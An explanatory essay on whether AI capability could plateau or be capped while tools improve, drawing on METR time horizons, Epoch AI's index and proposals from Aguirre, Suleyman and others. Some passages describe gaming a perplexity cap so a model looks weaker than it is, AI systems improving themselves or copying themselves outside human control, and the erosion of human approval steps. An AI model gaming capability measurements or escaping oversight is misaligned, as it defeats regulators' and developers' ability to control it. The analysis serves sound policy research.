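# Whether AI capability can be held at a fixed level while useful tools keep improving

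## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can do many kinds of mental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model's general capability is how well it performs across those tasks. General capability has risen steeply for years, and some people expect the rise to stop, while others want to stop it. Both groups tend to assume that products built on these models would still become cheaper, more dependable and more common, so useful tools could keep improving while general capability stayed within a narrow range.

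Suppose, for example, that in 2030 a company sells a coding assistant whose underlying model is no more capable than the best models of late 2026. The product is still much better than earlier coding assistants. It costs a small fraction as much to run, breaks working code less often, and does routine work in places that had no such tool before, such as a hospital's billing office.

An enhancement is a rise in the general capability of the best models, and a tool improvement is a gain in usefulness without such a rise. The 2030 assistant has had four years of tool improvement and no enhancement. A rough test is whether a gain carries over to other kinds of work. If engineers connect the assistant to the hospital's billing software and write tests for it, the assistant gets better only at billing code. If they retrain the model and it gets better at billing code, chemistry and contract law,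 they have enhanced it.

The upper limit, or bound, could arise on its own or be chosen. A plateau is a bound that arises from technical or economic limits, for example because data runs short, larger models stop paying for themselves, or researchers run out of ideas. In early 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the standard way of improving models, by training ever larger ones on text, might be "hitting a wall". A cap is a bound that people impose. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers promise not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A customer in 2030 might not notice the difference, but under a plateau the assistant's makers would be trying and failing to build a stronger model, while under a cap they might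 know how to build one and choose not to.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Whether either kind of bound could work depends on what it would have to hold still, and a model's abilities have several sources.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers start with a network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random. They feed it text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the true text more likely. After many repetitions, the network has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, because all of that helps it predict the next token. Pachocki holds that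 most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence this process produces.

The resulting base model can continue text but does not yet follow instructions well. Post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, improves this. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt (for code, by running the program, for example), and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, credits this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The effect can be large. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same score for text prediction, but in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives general capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference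 to reinforcement learning.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it replies, and on hard problems longer reasoning tends to help. If running the 2030 assistant becomes ten times cheaper, the company can cut its price, or it can keep the price and let the model reason ten times longer. Lower cost can therefore add some capability, even though it seems like the most harmless tool improvement.

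The last part is the software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. It gives the model access to files and tools, runs tests on what the model writes, and sends failed work back for another try. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. If the claim is right, most of the assistant's progress between 2026 and 2030 has to come from the harness and from cheaper computing.

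### Three ways to measure the thing that must stand still

The oldest measure looks only at pretraining. Developers take text that the model has never seen and compute its pretraining loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the tokens in a three-token passage, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and e to that power is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and lower is better for both.

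With base-2 logarithms, the same arithmetic gives 1, 2 and 3 bits. Greene explains that these are the fewest bits anyone with the model could use to store each token without losing it. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, but a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a fixed sample from its internal codebase. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes scores hard to compare between model families, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining,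 so it could stay flat while the assistant, or the model inside it, changed a great deal.

A capability index tries to cover the whole model. The best known comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It pools results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) and borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of them together so that

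$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test, have the same difficulty, about 145, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly wider than the 20 points between those two models.

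Critics doubt that each of these points represents the same amount of capability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Uneven points matter less for enforcing a cap than for measuring a growth rate, because a cap only requires knowing whether a new model is above or below a line. A ranking is enough for that, provided the benchmarks stay hard enough to tell models apart.

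The time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks ranged from one second to around 30 hours of human work. Picking out a shell script in a list of files takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against task length for each model. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. The time the model itself spends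 on a task does not affect its horizon.

An AI's measured time horizon depends on whose working time is used as the baseline. On repairs to the team's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times could be an hour or two based on maintainers' times, so any rule written in hours would have to specify which group it uses.

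### The four conditions

For general capability to stay bounded while tools improve, four things would have to be true:

1. Useful abilities are separable from general capability.
2. The bounded quantity is measurable.
3. Progress does not flow round the limit by other routes.
4. Every important developer keeps to it.

The claim requires that tools can become more useful without becoming more capable, and the need for reliability makes that difficult. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. They also found that the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose a late-2026 assistant completes ten-hour tasks half the time and two-hour tasks 80% of the time, but customers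 want 80% on the ten-hour tasks. If the fivefold ratio persisted, an assistant that good would complete fifty-hour tasks half the time, so the 50% horizon, which was supposed to stay fixed, would have grown fivefold. Checks specific to one job, like the hospital's billing tests, avoid this problem because the reliability they add does not carry over to unrelated work. A general gain in reliability, however, looks a lot like a gain in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar connection between usefulness and danger, according to the German technology site heise online, whose summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that large gains in performance also amplify potential risks.

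Measurement has to be good enough to settle disputes, which is a higher bar than research requires. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate could not have settled whether the model was within a legal cap of 20 hours. The uncertainty came from a shortage of very long tasks with properly timed human attempts, which newer test suites can ease for a while. But the November 2026 update from METR, the organization that developed the time horizon, is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title says those capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

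A capped measure also has to be hard to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately obvious example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with such a token, however capable the model is. Larsen and colleagues worry about subtler versions of this trick, and about honest changes of method that make it unclear whether anyone has cheated. They conclude that a perplexity limit would need either good faith from the companies or competent auditors.

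Even if capability is measured perfectly, a cap on pretraining alone lets developers keep improving models through post-training or by using more inference compute. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast over time as they did at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the leading companies' models, and it comes from a period when developers were under no pressure to work around a cap.

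A plateau in base models can be mistaken for a plateau in general capability. Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Over the same period, Epoch AI's capabilities index rose steeply, from about 126 to about 152. General capability will level off only if every route to improving it flattens, or if the routes that remain open depend on the one that has stalled.

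In the last condition, "important" means any developer able to build a model above the limit, so the list gets longer as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Larsen and colleagues say that unless a cap also restrains research, companies keep discovering better training methods that they may not use at full strength. This stored progress, or overhang, can leak or be stolen, and it makes defection tempting because a company that breaks the limit can catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit because they think the benefit of the delay probably outweighs the harm from the later spurt. But they want a reasonable third party to adjudicate it, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

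A plateau set by a technical limit requires only separability and the absence of other routes. A cap also requires measurement and compliance, but people can choose where to set it.

### Why the range has to be narrow

A bound on capability is hard to place because it has to be high enough to allow useful tools and low enough to prevent what people fear. The level that useful tools need is easier to estimate, at least for software. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks of about ten minutes match the easiest meaningful steps of a real project, that the shortest jobs worth paying for on their own take about an hour, and that an eight-hour task is a substantial piece of work. Even the low end of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is well past one hour, so a bound at the level of late 2026 would leave the coding assistant plenty to do.

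The level at which AI becomes dangerous is much harder to identify. Kwa and colleagues list as dangers the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that copy and adapt themselves outside human control. Kaplan's central fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human oversight. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build smarter systems despite a cap on perplexity. If they are right, freezing pretraining at the late-2026 level would not limit how capable AI could become.

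There may be little room to improve the coding assistant without also improving its ability to do AI research. The assistant is useful because it can finish long software tasks without help, and much of AI research consists of such tasks. Seven of the 170 tasks used to measure the original time horizon were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering, scored on the same scale as the ordinary programming tasks. A limit that allows the assistant to do a full day's programming unaided may therefore also allow it to do a full day's work on developing its successor.

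## Will AI capability level off by itself?

If AI capability leveled off by itself, nobody would have to decide where to set a limit. In August 2025, many people thought it had leveled off, after OpenAI released the long-anticipated GPT-5 to a lukewarm reaction.

### The case from August 2025

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explained how progress might have stalled. GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved greatly because they were bigger models pretrained on more text. After GPT-4, companies kept scaling up but the gains shrank, so in late 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He expected "incrementally better products, but not the continued large leaps in ability" that AI executives were promising.

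Much of Newport's evidence was about what the models were like to use. GPT-5 was better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others, and more than 4,000 users signed a petition asking for the older GPT-4o back. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, told him that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones, although benchmark scores had gone up.

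On August 9, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025), argued against the prediction that one model would start improving itself and leave the rest behind. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "the leading models are clustering around similar performance benchmarks", that companies kept leapfrogging each other, and that models were specializing. He said open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. He expected specialized applications to handle the "last mile" of real problems, while people went on setting the goals and checking the results. He called this situation "Goldilocks" and added that it could change.

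Sacks's post was about the distance between competitors, though people sometimes mistake it for a prediction of a plateau. In it he praised strong improvement in quality, usability and price. He was right that the leading models were close together, and they stayed close as their scores rose. In Epoch AI's data for August 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 146 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 144. By December the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150.

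Newport's argument fits the same data less well. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, scores about 105, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore about as large as the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4, although the InstructGPT score is very uncertain. GPT-5 felt like a small step because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4, and anyone who had used o3 that spring already had most of the gain.

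The growth rate is stronger evidence against Newport's view. Epoch AI fitted trend lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and got the best fit with a break in April 2024. The best score rose about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 afterward. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the industry's shift to reinforcement learning, which Newport took as a sign that progress was fading. He may still have been right about pretraining in those years, since OpenAI's published loss curve fits that part of his account, but he was wrong to assume that post-training could only make minor refinements.

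The size of the speed-up is uncertain because the fit is based on 17 frontier models. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio of the growth rate after the break to the rate before it is 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve fits better than one with a sudden break. But even a ratio of 1.3 means that growth sped up, while a plateau would require it to slow down.

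### Slow effects and official scenarios

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that adoption of AI will take decades, as it did with electricity, though the essay is often grouped with arguments that capability will plateau. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from the building of products and from the much slower process of adoption, in which organizations rearrange their work around a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress in methods will stop. Their thesis would still hold if capability kept doubling while hospitals and courts changed slowly, so it does not support a bound on general capability.

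Governments have treated a stall as something to plan for. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for 2030. In one, called "AI Disappoints", capability is only slightly beyond that of 2023 systems, and businesses adopt narrow tools gradually. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, described four paths it considered plausible, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Neither report is a forecast, and the British scenario already looks dated because it put the stall near the level of GPT-4.

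In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts which scenario would best fit AI in 2030. On average, they gave a 28% chance to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming society. The scenario describes how capable AI will be in 2030 but not whether it will still be improving, so 28% is not the probability of a plateau. A plateau at the level of late 2026 might not count as slow under the panel's definitions.

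### How fast capability has grown

Time horizons show much the same trend as Epoch AI's index. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 110 days. They also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

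A rough check with the endpoints gives a similar pace. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 to 27 hours took five doublings over about 21 months, or a little over four months each.

Measuring from a different starting point doesn't show whether progress has slowed. The rise from Cotra's figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 27 hours nine months later is barely more than one doubling, which could suggest a slowdown. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the first is very uncertain.

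The evidence from forecasts is similarly mixed. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. By March she thought this guess was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from harder tasks. That guess already assumed rapid growth, so a figure near it is not evidence of a plateau.

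### What could still stop it

AI capability could stop growing because developers run out of the resources needed to improve it. They have been at least quadrupling the computing power used in their largest training runs each year, which requires more chips, electricity, data and money.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated when physical limits would constrain AI training. Electric power looked like the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing. Even so, the study concluded that by 2030 a developer could probably run a training job about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. These limits would slow growth around the end of the decade, but only gradually, because companies can keep building power plants and chip factories at a lower rate.

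Text may run short sooner. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases that shortage because the model learns from its own attempts, but those attempts are harder to grade outside code and mathematics (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). For example, it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree. If capability stalls for lack of data, it will probably stall first in work that is hard to grade.

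Money is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would cost around $14 billion each, which the largest technology companies could pay if they expected to earn it back. If investors lost confidence, the growth could stop much earlier, and engineering estimates would not predict that.

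Reinforcement learning gives one more reason to expect some slowing. When reasoning models first appeared, this stage used a small share of the computing power, so developers could multiply it many times over without building much. Once it uses about as much compute as pretraining, a company can expand it only as fast as its total computing power grows. Epoch AI's notes on Grok 4, from July 2025, give estimates for reinforcement learning that range from 10% to 100% of the pretraining compute, with the top figure coming from xAI's launch presentation. On this reasoning, growth in horizons should begin to drop back toward its older pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures had not shown this drop as of November 2026.

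### A narrow range gives a plateau about a year

The claim needs capability to stop inside a particular range, and stopping eventually is not enough. If horizons double every T months, the time they take to cross a range whose top is R times its bottom is

$$t = T \times \log_2 R$$

A tenfold range spans log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, crossing it takes 3.6 × 3.32, or about 12 months.

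Suppose the range starts at the current frontier, 27 hours, and ends at 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. On the present trend, the best models would pass the top of that range in November 2027. If the range runs from 10 hours to 100, they are already partway up and would pass the top in less than seven months. Even a hundredfold range would last only two years.

Real plateaus seldom arrive overnight, so the growth rate might instead fade. To keep the total further growth below tenfold forever, it would have to fall by half every 8.3 months or so, starting immediately. Older and slower estimates of the doubling time allow more room:

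| Estimate of doubling time | Doubling time | Time to cross a tenfold range | Growth must halve every |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since 2019 | 6.5 months | 21 months | 15 months |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Even the slowest of these would reach the top of the range in late summer 2028. Most of the physical limits look likely to constrain growth around 2030, by which time a steady 3.6-month doubling would have multiplied horizons about a thousandfold. That figure isn't a literal forecast, but it shows how late these limits would come. Limits on power and chips could well stop the growth, but at a level far above any range that someone would call narrow. Of the limits above, only a financial crash or a shortage of gradable work looks able to take effect in time.

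Could the curve itself show where the levelling-off will come? METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it can't. Growth that levels off often follows an S-shaped curve:

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}} \;\approx\; K e^{-r t_0} \cdot e^{rt} \quad \text{while } t \text{ is well before } t_0$$

Here h is the horizon, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time when the curve is halfway to the ceiling. Early data determine r and the product K·e^(−rt₀), but a high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon can give the same product. Small changes in the data therefore produce very different estimates of K. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fitted METR's earlier data equally well but gave very different forecasts. So the smooth trend is weaker evidence against a plateau next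 year than it looks on a chart. The case against one rests more on the lack of a known cause that would act so soon.

### Do time horizons track real work?

The calculation has every weakness of the time horizon, but they don't all matter equally. An error in the level of the horizons changes when models reach a given point, while only an error in the doubling time changes how long the range lasts.

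Estimates of models' time horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in both directions. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human completion times treated as uncertain, and found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

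In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would make the 12-month window 11 to 13 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could differ. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with the method unchanged.

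*How to game the METR plot* raises the concern that METR's method partly creates the steady trend. Because METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, solving one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend, and METR mostly tests models it expects to push the frontier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

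If anything, this correction is evidence against a plateau. The best models passed through the easy part of the scale in 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent growth in those years was easier to achieve. They have since improved at the same pace or faster on the part where each doubling is harder. Nobody yet knows how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, where the example range lies.

The most serious doubt is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. Even among computing tasks, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models process images poorly. In November METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had gone from "clearly below the bar" to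 "borderline above the bar" within a year. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Hong, at Epoch AI, similarly found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI's figures on its own research, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), show that its agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. If both horizons grow at the same speed, this gap would mean only that real work runs a year behind the benchmark.

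Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do not grow at the same speed. He compared the company's internal data with a projection of METR's trend, this time at 80% reliability. The projected horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projection from June to October.

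These numbers have several limitations. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a group are impossible or badly described, no model can reach 80% on that group, however capable it is. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead. Staff probably also hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. And June to October is only long enough for about one doubling at METR's pace.

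Still, if Naam is right about the growth rate and horizons on real work double once a year, a tenfold range would last about 40 months, until early 2030. Power and chips are expected to run short around then, so capability could plateau within a fairly narrow range without anyone imposing a limit.

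## Who proposes to stop enhancement, and what would they keep?

If capability doesn't level off within a narrow range by itself, only a cap can keep it there. People were arguing about whether anyone could impose one long before language models existed, and the same disagreements appear in the proposals of 2025 and 2026.

### Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought nobody could hold AI capability at a fixed level. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted machines of greater than human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress toward them to continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. He argued that advances in automation bring economic or military advantages, so passing a law against them "merely assures that someone else will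 get them first".

Vinge also doubted that building rules into such machines could make them safe. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than one without them, so competition would favor the more dangerous machine. For example, a coding assistant that has to ask before every risky step finishes less work than one that doesn't, and customers may prefer the one that finishes more.

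Vinge considered how he might be wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most computer scientists believed, hardware would stop improving before machines could match them. People would be left with very powerful devices and no way to improve them further. Vinge thought they would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress". Some people expect a similar plateau today.

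In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up work on technologies that can copy themselves.

Joy said his unease began at a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who became his best-known opponent. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which nanotechnology researchers, for example, could give up machines that copy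 themselves in the natural environment and keep the rest of the field.

The other objection to Joy was about enforcement. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to him on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. It argued that stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on the new technologies would be harder still, and that doing so by force would produce a "frightening dystopia".

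Most proposals today follow Kurzweil in targeting a small part of the technology, and they try to keep the rest of AI. They still need to answer Vinge's argument, which assumes that whoever builds the forbidden machine gains from it.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, rejects that assumption. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would absorb power rather than give it to its builders. If so, a country that gave up AGI would lose no power that it could have had.

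Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system is full AGI if it matches or exceeds the best humans in all three. He thinks people are so effective because they combine these properties, and that a machine that did the same could replace them wholesale. He wants governments to close the "gates" to such systems, and especially to superintelligence, the highly superhuman version.

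Aguirre calls everything else Tool AI and wants companies to keep building it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, gives examples with one property each. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. He would also allow systems with two of the properties, although he says they carry more risk and need major efforts to manage. One example is a passive "oracle", a smart and general system that answers questions but takes no action. He would also allow general systems at human level, and composite systems in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways people can follow.

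Under this proposal, the coding assistant of 2030 would have to stay near human-level intelligence, because its underlying model is general and it can work for a full day without help. To sell a smarter version, the company would have to either make it less autonomous, perhaps by having an engineer approve each change, or confine it to one kind of work, such as billing software.

By itself, this rule is much looser than a cap on general capability, because it would let a passive oracle become smarter indefinitely. Aguirre therefore adds hard limits on the computing power used to train and run models. He would set these limits in law and build them into the chips, and he considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialized AI hardware.

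Two legal measures would support the limits. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they were not careless, while makers of more limited systems would be protected from it. Regulators would also set tiered rules, requiring extensive proof of safety before anyone builds the most capable systems.

People would stay closely involved in what the tools do and would keep the important decisions. Where a tool acts by itself, its maker would have to guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Suppose a company guarantees that its assistant takes at most one unauthorized action in a million. If 10,000 copies each take 1,000 actions a day, the guarantee still permits ten unauthorized actions every day. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs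 about software can bring the probability close to zero. People can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he describes extending this to the software around a model, or to the model itself, as a very ambitious program.

He also admits that under his plan, cures for diseases would take longer, developers could not freely publish the most powerful models, and many people would probably still lose their jobs over a period of years. He argues that waiting is worth it because nearly everyone would still get the benefits later, whereas a mistake made in a rush could be irreversible. Even so, many people would miss out on those benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still favors slowing down, but if he is right about what AI can do for medicine, each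 year of delay would mean more deaths like his father's.

A more basic difficulty is that today's models are above the best humans in some work and below ordinary professionals in other work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Yet Hong found that recent models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. A regulator applying Aguirre's rule would have to decide which kinds of work count toward "human level", and that decision would determine whether the leading models were already illegal.

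It is also unclear whether the tools Aguirre would keep are safe enough. In March 2025 he judged Tool AI "probably manageable", at least while it stays comparable to the most advanced systems of that time. The longest time horizons have grown about 32-fold since then, so a cap at today's level would already exceed the level he was judging.

His answer to Vinge also works only for AGI itself. Even if AGI would take power away from whoever built it, a system just short of AGI would be extremely valuable to its owner. Companies and countries would have strong reasons to get as close to AGI as possible, although nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

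### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft chose a similar combination of properties without asking for a law. In November 2025 it launched a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division (Rediff, 2025). Suleyman called the goal "humanist superintelligence", which he described as systems that solve particular problems, mostly in one field, and stay within limits that people set. Such a system could be far better than any doctor at diagnosis, or speed up the search for cleaner energy. He ruled out an open-ended system with a high degree of autonomy.

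Suleyman would therefore hold back autonomy and generality and let intelligence rise far above human level. Aguirre's scheme would permit much of this, since a superhuman diagnostic system has only one of the three properties if it stays narrow and doctors make the decisions. But Suleyman set no numerical limit, and Microsoft's plan applies only to Microsoft. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* listed Microsoft among the rivals speeding up work on far more capable systems.

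Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks competition would weaken this kind of restraint. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he agrees that AI could remain a "mere tool" in theory but calls it almost impossible in practice. He argues that users will give a goal to a model that has none, someone will build software that lets it act for itself, and companies will stop having a person approve its work once the approvals no longer improve the result. All of this can happen without the AI malfunctioning or anyone misusing it, if each company does what works best for it at the time.

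He adds that the last human in the process may matter most. The process can go only as fast as any person who has to take part, so removing the last one could bring a very large gain. The temptation to do so would then be strongest just when an AI was about to stop being a tool.

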